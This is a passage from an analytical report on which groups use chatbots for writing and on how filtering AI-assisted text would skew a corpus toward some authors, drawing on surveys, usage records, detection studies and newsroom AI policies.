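OpenAI's records cover far more people and include phones. Gizmodo reported that adults aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues. The study excluded users who gave an age under 18.

Pew counted people, whereas OpenAI counted messages, so in OpenAI's figure a young user who sends 40 messages a day counts as much as 40 older users who send one each. This may partly explain why OpenAI's figure looks much more lopsided than Pew's finding that Americans in their thirties and forties are about as likely to use chatbots daily as those under 30. OpenAI's figure is also global, and many countries have younger populations than the United States. In India, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*, 18- to 24-year-olds send a larger share of messages than any other age group. Users enter their own ages, so a 16-year-old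 who claims to be 18 would be counted in the youngest adult group.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, but that the share from people over 35 was growing. By the second quarter, the older group's share was "5% higher" than a year before, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). It is unclear whether this means a relative increase of 5% or a rise of five percentage points. In France and Czechia, the share rose by more than ten points. This agrees with Pew's finding that the ratio between young and old users has fallen. However, "over 35" includes both 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds, so the growth may come mostly from middle-aged people.

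None of these figures includes people who don't use ChatGPT. A university's records can include non-users, because the university knows which students had access to its chatbot but didn't use it. Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel (2026), in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education*, analysed records from February 2025 for 76,485 distance-learning students at a German university that offers its own AI tutor. That month, 64% of students born from 1997 onwards used the tutor, compared with 51% of those born in 1981–1996 and 50% of those born in 1965–1980. The share among students born before 1965 was 38%, but there were only 132 of them.

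Among students who all had the tool on their course pages, those in their late forties and fifties used it almost as much as those in their thirties. Older people who enrol in an online degree are probably unusually comfortable with technology, and tutoring is different from writing. Younger students were also more often early in their degrees, where more courses include the tutor. Still, the result suggests that part of the wider age gap could shrink as AI becomes standard in software people already use.

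Company records and surveys differ on which gender uses generative AI more. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did by July 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI found that people with such names accounted for most usage worldwide. Pew and Eurostat still find slightly more users among men than among women, and Pew finds that men use chatbots more often.

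Some of the clash may come from geography. OpenAI lists Brazil, Colombia and Poland among the countries where women's names most outnumber men's in messages, and Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali among those where men's names dominate. The donated histories fit this pattern, since 55% of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Brazilian participants were women and 76% of their Pakistani participants were men. (They recruited on a website for paid online tasks, whose membership could have a similar skew.)

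OpenAI's method could also distort the result. According to its data guide, OpenAI classifies a first name as masculine or feminine only if more than 95% of people with that name have that gender, and it excludes everyone else from the comparison. The records also cover only OpenAI's individual plans. If men more often have an account through an employer or prefer another company's chatbot, women's share of ChatGPT use would overstate their share of all AI use. So the survey-based expectation that a filter would remove somewhat more of men's writing is doubtful, at least outside the United States and Europe.

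### How much of the use is writing

Chatterji and colleagues classified messages automatically, so that no researcher read them. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages over the study period, according to United Nations University. The number of messages about writing still roughly quadrupled, because total use grew very fast. Work messages grew 3.4-fold in the year to June 2025, and other messages grew eightfold.

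In the study's more detailed categories, 54% of writing requests were for editing, critiquing or translating the user's own text, which is below the two-thirds that United Nations University gives. Editing or critique made up 10.6% of all messages and translation 4.5%, while writing as a whole made up 28.1%. Using either share, only about 8 to 11 of every 100 ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 asked for new text, including fiction and summaries.

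Some of what remains isn't writing in the ordinary sense. David Deming, an economist and co-author of the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that much of the category consists of summarising documents, critiquing opinion pieces or cutting 1,000 words to 800. A person who asks for a summary of a long report may never publish the summary. If Ruth, the retired letter-writer, asked ChatGPT whether her letter was convincing and then revised it herself, the letter would still be unassisted, though her message to ChatGPT would count as writing.

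The editing category is too broad to show how much text a filter would remove. OpenAI's classifier defines it as improving or modifying text the user provides, which includes anything from fixing a comma to replacing every sentence. Messages also don't correspond to texts, because one cover letter can take a dozen messages while a single request can produce a whole article.

Writing makes up a larger share of use at work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that it accounts for 39.6% of work-related conversations in OpenAI's global data. The share varies by job, reaching 52% of work messages among people in management and business, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This fits the surveys, in which professionals and better-educated people used chatbots more. A filter that keeps only human-written text would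 probably remove much of the professional writing by managers whose workplaces don't ban chatbots.

But work accounts for at most about half of the writing people do with ChatGPT. More than 70% of messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work, so writing for work made up no more than about 12% of all messages, compared with 24% for all writing. A workplace ban doesn't affect the rest, including Hana's newsletter for residents.

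The Australian study found a much higher share for work, 71% of writing conversations. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who used a chatbot through a special website and agreed to share what they typed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that such collections lean towards technical users. In the chat histories donated for their own study, personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. The share of conversations in which people delegated a task did not grow over three years, while the share in which they just expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more. Someone who tells a chatbot about their day produces no AI-assisted text for a filter to remove, but they might otherwise have written about it on a blog.

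### Use by country

OpenAI publishes a ranking of countries by the number of messages sent per resident. It works out which country a message came from using the sender's internet address.

Richer countries tend to rank higher. Among the ten countries OpenAI selected for rising fastest in early 2026, Austria was 11th, Costa Rica 33rd, Japan 35th and Brazil 42nd, while Haiti was 82nd, Tanzania 96th and Papua New Guinea 104th. Countries selected this way aren't a fair sample, and Costa Rica's place above Japan shows that income alone doesn't determine rank. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its chatbot Claude, as evidence that use is heavily concentrated in high-income markets.

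Poorer countries are catching up in relative terms. OpenAI found that since July 2023, weekly users had grown fastest in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. But fast relative growth is easier from a low base, so, as with the age gap, the difference in percentage points may still be widening.

Ranks give only the order of countries, so a country can drop several places while its use grows quickly, and the difference in use between 40th and 50th place could be large or trivial.

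National averages of chatbot use probably exaggerate how much more recent writing a human-only corpus would keep from poor countries than from rich ones. The difference probably holds per inhabitant, but a corpus can only contain text by people who write in public. Suppose 90% of people in one country are online and 45% use a chatbot, while in another 30% are online and 15% use one. Use per inhabitant is three times as high in the first country, but half of the people online use a chatbot in both. If online users write about equally often in the two countries, a filter would remove about the same proportion of each country's online writing.

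More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, so the problem also affects corpora in other languages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that translation between Urdu and English was common enough in Pakistan to form its own topic. An English-only corpus that counts machine translation as a substantial rewrite could therefore lose many Pakistani writers, even though the country's average use is low. The remaining writers would be those who write English comfortably without help, and they are likely to have had more schooling.

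### Use that no record captures

Each company's records cover only its own users, and OpenAI publishes only part of its records. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers plans managed by individuals and excludes organisations' accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that this omission probably understates business use. It could also understate how much professional writing a filter would remove, since a company that buys accounts for its staff presumably wants them to use the tool.

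According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the sample also excludes people who have refused to let the company train models on their messages. These people might care more about privacy or independence than other users. If so, the records under-represent users with those values, which would slightly skew a comparison of users with non-users.

Accounts don't always correspond to people. A couple who share an account appear under one name and age. A person with separate accounts for home and work appears twice, or only once if the employer manages the work account. Location is also uncertain, because a VPN can make a message seem to come from another country. OpenAI leaves out countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate, but people there who use it through a VPN may be counted in another country's total.

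AI built into other software is probably the largest omission. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that their data miss people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, search engines or Google's Gemini. The household data also miss AI in word processors and on phones. These tools take less initiative to use than a chatbot, because an offer to rewrite a sentence can appear while someone is typing. They could reach many people who would never open ChatGPT, including older people with little interest in technology. If Ruth accepted a suggestion to improve her letter, she could still be a non-user in every record described here.

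## Detection studies of whose published writing contains AI text

Surveys and usage records show who uses chatbots, but not what those people publish. Detection studies estimate how much published text AI wrote or rewrote, which is closer to what a filter would remove. But they rarely identify the author. Most researchers have only a web address, a postcode or the country of a university.

### How a share differs from a verdict

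A detector can be wrong about many individual texts and still give a good estimate of how many texts in a collection are AI-assisted. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-assisted texts and wrongly flags 2% of unassisted ones. In a collection of 1,000 texts, 100 of them AI-assisted, it flags 80 of those and 18 of the other 900. A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate from the 98 flags that 100 texts were AI-assisted, but can't calculate which 18 were wrongly flagged or which 20 were missed. Building a human-only corpus requires classifying each text, so using this detector would exclude 18 unassisted texts and include 20 AI-assisted ones.

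Some researchers avoid verdicts altogether. For *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often words appear in texts from before ChatGPT. They then had a chatbot boil such texts down to bullet points and expand them again, and counted the words in the results. The estimate for a new collection is the mixture of the two that best fits its word counts. For example, if a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of a chatbot's sentences and 4% of the new ones, a chatbot probably produced about a quarter of the new sentences. (The real method combines many words.)

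Liang and colleagues tested the method on sets of text in which they knew the share of AI writing. When a chatbot had written 17.5% of a set of consumer complaints, the method estimated 19.4%, and when it had written none, the method estimated 1.8%. An error of two points hardly matters for a total of 18%, but it could matter for a small difference between two groups.

### Web pages

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language web pages through an AI-text detector called Open Pangram. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. The researchers drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026.

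In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% did. The rates also differed by web address ending. Sites ending in .com are mostly commercial, and those ending in .edu and .gov belong mainly to American universities and government bodies.

| Address | Early 2021 | Late 2021 | Early 2026 | Pages in the 2026 sample |
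|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 1.04% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 1.02% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 0.34% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.23% | 0.76% | 669 |

ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the flags from that year are probably nearly all false positives. The 2026 rate for .gov represents only about five flagged pages, and the rate was higher in late 2024 (1.72%), so these data can't show whether AI text on government sites has increased.

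A larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher figures. It sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive and corrected for both kinds of detector error. It estimates that 24% of all pages contained AI text in August 2026. By domain, the estimates are 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. For English pages alone, the estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure.

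Both teams used Open Pangram, but only Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors, which explains part of the gap. Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages, and the detector missed over a quarter of the English AI text in Visokay and colleagues' tests. Correcting for these misses and for 1% false positives would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%. The teams also used different settings. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, against Pew's 1%, so it was evidently more sensitive and probably caught AI text that Pew's missed. They also dropped menus and very short pages before running the detector. Pew's figure is therefore probably too low, but the true level remains uncertain because the correction relies partly on tests with chatbots from 2023.

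The two studies rank the domains in the same order. The effect on a human-only corpus depends on the keep rate, the share of a group's texts that the filter keeps. A .edu page would be 1.09 times as likely to be kept as a .com page on Pew's figures, and 1.33 times as likely on Visokay and colleagues' figures. The imbalance among the remaining pages is therefore much smaller than the ninefold difference in Pew's flag rates.

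### Whether old pages explain the low institutional rates

A university site full of pages from 2015 would have a low rate of AI text even if its staff now wrote everything with a chatbot. Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* doesn't show whether this happens, because only about 10–15% of the pages had a publication date, those pages aren't a random subset of the web, and Pew doesn't break page age down by domain.

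A rough calculation suggests that age can't be the whole explanation. If new .edu pages contained AI text as often as other new pages (35%), the overall .edu rate of 1.03% would mean at most 3 in 100 .edu pages were newer than ChatGPT. The same calculation for the whole web gives 29 in 100. Universities regularly post news, events and course pages, so 3 in 100 seems too few.

Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, text length and how well connected a site is, which narrowed the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 percentage points to 18.9. They did not adjust for page age. The adjusted figure also depends heavily on their statistical model, because most of the combinations of traits found across the web don't occur on .gov sites. Old pages probably lower the rates for institutional sites somewhat, and workplace rules may lower them too.

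*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied new web pages, using monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025 and the oldest saved copy of each page. The researchers ran the longest paragraph of each English page through a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025, Pangram classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

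Pew treats this figure as agreeing with its own 35%, but the two cover different sets of pages. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages that were new in a given month in 2025, while Pew's covers everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026, including pages from early 2023, when little of the web contained AI text. If the share has kept rising, a pooled figure of 35% implies a higher share among the newest pages.

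Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI text had a higher average score for positive sentiment than human text (0.70 against 0.34), and that AI pages resembled one another more in meaning. Some of this may reflect subject matter, since advertising was already positive in tone before chatbots, but these differences could also bias text collections that contain AI writing.

### Small sites and other languages

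Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group. The two least central groups consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. These two groups account for about four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021.

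A filter would therefore shift a web corpus from small sites towards institutions. Much of the text it removed would be marketing copy, which may reveal little about anyone's values. The effect on private bloggers is less clear, because a blog hosted under a large platform's address is counted as part of the platform.

Visokay and colleagues found AI text about twice as often on pages only in English as on pages with no English (32.8% against 17.0%). However, their detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages in tests, and over half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests didn't cover. They corrected for the low average detection rate but could not correct for each language separately. Removing AI text would probably cut a larger share of web pages from an English corpus than from a French or Japanese one, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

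### Consumer complaints and the education gap

In complaints to a US government agency, human-only text leans slightly towards people with more education, whereas the education gap in surveys suggested it would lean towards people with less.

Liang and colleagues analysed 687,241 complaints about banks, lenders and other financial companies, made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between January 2022 and August 2024. They estimated that AI-assisted text made up 1.5% of sentences before ChatGPT, 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. The share of complaints with at least some AI text could be higher.

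The bureau records each person's postcode but not their education, so Liang and colleagues sorted areas by whether the share of adults with a bachelor's degree was above or below the state median. By the third quarter of 2024, the AI share was 19.9% in less-educated areas and 17.4% in more-educated ones. The gap was slightly larger within highly urban areas, at 21.4% against 17.8%, so the difference doesn't come from less-educated areas being more urban.

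A constant detection error probably doesn't explain the difference either. The two kinds of area had similar estimates in early 2023 and diverged later, but an error caused by plainer wording, for example, should have been there from the start.

But differences between areas may not hold between individuals. Suppose graduates make up 20% of the complainants in one area and 50% in another. In the first, AI accounts for 30% of graduates' text and 17.4% of other people's. In the second, the shares are 20% and 14.8%. Graduates use AI more in both areas, yet the averages are 19.9% for the less-educated area and 17.4% for the other, the same figures Liang and colleagues found. Something else about the less-educated area would have to raise AI use at every level of education. It might have younger residents or more people who speak English as a second language.

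The study also doesn't establish who wrote the complaints. A company that helps people dispute their credit records could draft hundreds of complaints with a chatbot and file them under its clients' postcodes. Liang and colleagues don't separate such complaints from the rest. The AI share was 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia. They suggest that small samples may explain the extremes, but these states had 7,376 and 2,010 complaints, which seems too many for chance alone to produce such a gap. A few prolific drafters could produce it, and if they mainly served poorer areas, they could also account for the education gap.

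Another possible explanation is that people who find formal writing hard gain most from help with it. Liang and colleagues suggest something similar when they call chatbots possible "equalizing tools" for consumers. A complaint has to set out dates, sums and demands, and money depends on it, so someone who never uses a chatbot to text a friend might well use one to write a complaint. This could reconcile the result with Zhu and Molnar's survey, in which better-educated Americans used chatbots more for messages. No one has tested the explanation on complaints, though research on scientists gives it some support.

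Some of these complaints might not have been written without a chatbot. If so, the same people stayed silent before 2022, and filtering out their complaints would again leave their views out of the corpus, this time by discarding a record that exists.

The 2.5-point gap is too small to matter much for measuring values. If AI text were removed, more-educated areas would keep 82.6% of their complaint text and less-educated areas 80.1%. The finding suggests that the large education gap in surveys can vanish in a particular kind of writing. It is weaker evidence that the gap has reversed in general.

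The urban-rural difference is larger, and is what one would expect from exposure to technology. In highly urban areas, 18.2% of complaint text was AI-assisted, compared with 10.9% elsewhere. Filtering out AI-assisted complaints would over-represent people in small towns and the countryside.

### Companies and the United Nations

Liang and colleagues found their clearest age pattern among companies. They studied LinkedIn job adverts up to October 2023, focusing on small firms because large ones often reuse old adverts. Among firms that posted no more than two adverts a year, the AI share was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. Firms founded between those dates had shares between these figures, with higher shares for newer firms. Across companies of all sizes, the AI share was about 3–4%.

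Liang and colleagues suggest that young firms may have younger staff, but they didn't measure this. New firms are less likely to have a personnel department or old adverts to reuse, which might also explain their use of AI. Job adverts probably reveal little about their writers' values, but they show that filtering out AI text can favour older organisations as well as older people.

Press releases contained more AI text. By September 2024, the share was 23.8% on the distribution service Newswire and 16.5% on PR Newswire, whose clients tend to be larger. It was 13.7% in press releases by United Nations country teams, so some large institutions use more AI help in their writing than American government sites seem to.

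In all four kinds of text, the growth of AI text slowed after late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggested that use may have levelled off or that chatbots' text may have become harder to detect. On the web, however, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### Scientific papers by country and first language

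Science has the largest differences between groups. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed about 1.2 million open-access papers in English. They took 379 words that became markedly more common in 2024, such as "delves" and "potential", and projected how common each would have been if the 2018–2022 trend had continued.

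One such word, "these", appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the old trend predicted 33%. Of the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, a quarter (17 out of 67) contained it, so AI must have helped write at least 25% of the abstracts. Repeating this with large sets of words gives a higher and tighter estimate. By December 2025, 89% of papers showed signs of AI help somewhere in the text.

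For 2025 as a whole, the estimated share of papers with signs of AI, grouped by the first author's country, ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 80% in Taiwan, 82% in China and 85% in South Korea. The share was 37% across countries where most people speak English natively, such as the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, and 72% across the rest of the world. A filter that removed every paper with signs of AI would therefore keep 63% of papers from the English-speaking countries and 28% of those from elsewhere.

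The method assumes that scientists' own vocabulary continued to follow its earlier trend. If scientists have picked up words from chatbots, the estimates are too high. The method also counts texts that AI only lightly edited, which this report treats as unassisted.

*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap. In over two million biomedical papers from 2021–2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences reached 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and 17.1% in English-speaking ones. If the filter removed only those sentences, about 81% and 83% of the text would remain, respectively.

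Differences in year and method explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also measure different units. A paper with one AI-edited paragraph counts in full in Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate but adds very little to Liu and colleagues'. Corpus compilers could therefore avoid much of the bias against second-language scientists by removing passages instead of whole papers. However, this would remove more text from Discussion sections than from Methods sections. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of Discussion sections and 32% of Methods sections at the end of 2025. The Discussion, where authors argue for what their results mean, probably reveals more about their priorities than a description of laboratory procedure does.

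Both studies classify authors by where they work, so a Korean scientist in London counts as British. There is less evidence on authors' first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) cites a study by Lin and Zhu that found significantly more AI-assisted writing among non-native speakers of English. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that AI-assisted papers had first authors outside English-speaking settings more often than either unassisted papers from the same period or papers from before chatbots. Some detectors wrongly flag second-language writing more often, which could inflate such differences. But in text from before ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues found slightly more apparent AI writing in English-speaking countries, so this error is unlikely to explain the later rise elsewhere.

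Scientists who find English harder also seem to gain more from AI help. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared researchers' output before and after they adopted chatbots with the output of similar researchers who didn't adopt them. Scholars with Asian names had the largest increase, between 43% and 89% depending on the preprint archive. A name is a crude guide to a person's first language. A larger gain also doesn't prove that these scholars were more likely to adopt chatbots, but it makes the explanation for the complaints more plausible.

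Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the claim about older authors. Among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, AI text increased more for those with under 15 years of publications than for senior ones. It also increased more for less-cited authors and those at lower-ranked institutions. Among first authors, who usually write the draft, seniority made little difference outside English-speaking countries. Filtering out AI text would therefore leave a larger share of scientific writing by established authors, but the effect would be smaller where nearly everyone needs help with English.

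Authors with earlier exposure to the technology, those who had published on AI before 2023, showed an additional increase of just over one percentage point. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, found a larger contrast in peer reviews, scientists' assessments of one another's papers. After ChatGPT's release, AI text rose sharply in reviews for machine-learning conferences but did not rise significantly in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Reviewers do nearly the same task in both, so the difference probably comes from the reviewers themselves or the rules they work under.

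### Newspapers and social platforms

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, all from the summer of 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The two classes together made up 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller papers. Filtering out AI text would therefore skew the remaining news towards big national papers, as it skews the remaining web towards well-connected sites.

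Articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, were flagged for AI text far more often than English ones (31.0% against 8.0%). Visokay and colleagues found the opposite on the web. Russell and colleagues suggest that small bilingual papers rely on machine translation. To check whether translation alone triggers the detector, they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, and the detector became less likely to flag them. The high rate is probably real, so the filter would remove a disproportionate share of the news written for Spanish-speaking Americans.

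Filtering out AI text would remove less of the writing on subjects that reveal the most about values. Articles on religion, crime and war had average AI scores of about 4–5%, compared with 16% for science and technology and 28% for weather. Only 1,453 of 34,608 writers had any flagged work, so most journalists would lose no articles.

Opinion articles are a better source of values than weather reports. In three national papers, the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 and 0.7% of all other articles. The rate for staff columnists was under 0.5%. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. Here the filter would favour professional writers over occasional contributors. Its effect on the age of the authors is unknown, though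 senators and chief executives tend to be older.

Evidence on social platforms is older and includes almost no information about who wrote the text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 that classed about 2.5% as AI-generated. It also cites estimates of roughly 40% for the essay site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora, and over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles. The rates have probably risen since. Still, the low figure for Reddit is consistent with the guess that people like Tomas, the student with the blog, write casual comments themselves and use the chatbot for longer pieces.

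### Which authors each kind of text would lose

The table compares keep rates for a filter that makes no mistakes. The figures are shares of text for complaints and job adverts, and shares of whole documents for everything else.

| Kind of text | Kept more | Kept less | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | English-speaking countries (63%) | Other countries (28%) | 2.25 |
| Web pages, 2026 | .edu sites (94%) | .com sites (71%) | 1.33 |
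| US newspapers, 2025 | English articles (92%) | Other languages (69%) | 1.33 |
| US newspapers, 2025 | Large papers (98%) | Smaller papers (91%) | 1.08 |
| Small firms' job adverts, 2023 | Founded before 1980 (96%) | Founded after 2015 (86%) | 1.12 |
| Complaints, 2024 | Less urban areas (89%) | Highly urban areas (82%) | 1.09 |
| Complaints, 2024 | More-educated areas (83%) | Less-educated areas (80%) | 1.03 |

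None of these studies records authors' ages, so they can't confirm that a filter favours older people. Career stage and the age of a firm suggest that it does, but both are poor substitutes for an author's age. The evidence is better for people who write in a second language and people who write without institutional backing. Surveys that sort people by age and education would not have identified either group.

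The effect differs by genre because people have different reasons to use a chatbot in each. A scientist in Seoul has to publish in English even if her English is weak, while a Korean commenting on a football forum can write in Korean. A columnist has an editor and a style to protect, while a guest contributor may have neither. So the same person can be well represented in one genre and nearly absent from another.

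The filter also removes more text from some genres than from others, which changes the mix of genres even if every group within a genre loses the same share. At the rates above (2.5% of posts, 77% of papers in 2025), a corpus of 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 biomedical papers would shrink to 975 posts and 230 papers, and Reddit's share would rise from 50% to 81%. The average value score would move towards the values expressed on Reddit, although nobody's values had changed. A researcher can prevent this by fixing each genre's weight in advance.

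## Workplace rules and surveys of professional writers

Government and university pages contain less AI text than commercial ones, and staff columnists at big national newspapers publish almost none. Rules against using chatbots at work could explain both. If so, a human-only corpus would keep an unusually large share of the writing by people like Hana, the civil servant whose department bars chatbots. But a rule reduces AI text in published writing only if it covers that writing and people follow it.

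### What the rules forbid

Some of the strictest rules are in journalism. The *New York Times* tells freelancers that they may not use generative AI to "help you write any part of a story", according to Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use*. They may brainstorm with a chatbot in general terms, but they may not use one to draft, edit or clean up their sentences. Staff journalists have separate guidelines and a set of approved AI tools, so this ban applies only to freelancers.

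Other publications ban AI drafting but allow some other kinds of help. The culture site A.V. Club states in its *AI Policy* (2026) that "AI authorship is strictly forbidden", but it permits spelling and grammar checkers. The magazine *Current Affairs* put its ban into a union contract. Werdmuller (2026) reports in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI* that its journalists may use AI while working on an article but not to write or illustrate it. The journalism site Nieman Lab asked 24 American newspapers about their opinion-page policies, and none of the editors who replied would accept an op-ed written by AI, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*.

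The BBC and the *Guardian* are less strict. The BBC's guidelines are more open to AI for analysis that helps journalists than for published content, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*. The *Guardian* lets AI draft photo descriptions, and people check AI output before publication. New University (2026), a student newspaper at the University of California, Irvine, mentions this policy in an editorial defending its own total ban on AI.

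Bans may also be less common than these examples suggest. The Reuters Institute surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 60% said their main outlet had guidelines on at least one AI issue, such as human oversight (44%) or transparency (42%). Only 20% said their outlet opposed AI, while 39% said it was supportive.

On 20 March 2026, the volunteer editors of English Wikipedia accepted a policy under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. (LLMs are large language models, the software behind chatbots.) Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions, which let editors use LLMs for basic copyedits to their own writing and for translating articles from another language's Wikipedia. The German edition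 had voted for a similar ban in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Under the exception for translation, Wikipedia's policy allows an article that a chatbot translated from French. Someone compiling human-only text from Wikipedia would have to remove that article if they count translation as a substantial rewrite.

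Most novelists work for themselves, so they have no employer to set workplace rules, though a publisher can refuse AI-written books. The UK government published a framework on generative AI for public servants in January 2024. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) found in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* that only 8% of UK public sector workers had heard of it in March 2025. More than half of the respondents in their international survey said there wasn't enough guidance on how to use AI. Hana's department may be unusual in having a clear ban that its staff know about.

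### What professional writers report

*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,481 writers in August and September 2025. Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that supplies writers to clients, paid for the survey. The agency and more than a dozen associations, newsletters and companies sent the questionnaire to writers in their networks. Because the respondents were volunteers from these networks, the shares below may not hold for writers in general.

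Bernoff analysed the 291 fiction authors separately and sorted the other 1,190 respondents by how they used AI. Advanced users worked with it daily and used it for at least six kinds of task each week. Basic users used it for three to five kinds a week, and dabblers for fewer.

| | Advanced users | Basic users | Dabblers | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of writing professionals | 15% | 17% | 29% | 39% |
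| Average age | 52 | 52 | 54 | 49 |
| Median income | $120,100 | $100,000 | $101,200 | $73,400 |
| Call AI a positive force for the profession | 57% | 45% | 25% | 3% |

Bernoff's non-users include people who use AI rarely. Only 22% of the writing professionals said they never used it for work.

Users and non-users differ widely in the last row of the table. If a filter kept mostly non-users' writing, hardly any of the remaining writers would think AI was good for their trade. But this is an opinion about AI rather than a general value, and self-interest could explain much of it. Almost half of the advanced users said AI had improved their career prospects, compared with 2% of non-users. It's also unclear whether writers avoid AI because they dislike it or dislike it because they haven't used it much.

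The survey gives some support to the claim that a filter for human-only text favours professions with constraints on AI use. In the survey, 67% of copy editors and 56% of journalists did not use generative AI, compared with 27% of people who write marketing content. A crude filter that kept only non-users' writing would therefore be about twice as likely to keep a journalist's work as a content marketer's.

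Journalists seem to use AI at least as much as workers in general. In Bernoff's sample, 44% of journalists used AI at least sometimes for writing, editing or research. In the same months, about 21% of American workers told Pew they did at least some of their work with AI. The two surveys recruited people differently and asked different questions, so the size of the gap means little. But a filter for human-only text could favour journalists over marketers without favouring them over plumbers or shop staff.

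Journalists' use of AI is also rising. In surveys by Cision, a company that sells public-relations software, the share of journalists who don't use AI fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption*. The latest survey covered nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 countries or regions, according to Abramo (2026), *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*. In Australia, 54% of journalists use AI in the newsroom, according to a 2026 report by the media database company Medianet.

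### Using AI without drafting with it

Much of this use would not involve AI in writing the published text. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 56% of UK journalists used AI for work at least weekly, but the survey defined AI broadly and the most common use was transcribing recordings. Only 10% had AI write first drafts of articles at least once a month, and 16% had it write parts of articles, such as headlines. A filter that removed only articles drafted by AI would probably have kept most British journalism in 2024. This fits the detection study of American newspapers a year later, in which about 9% of articles contained AI text.

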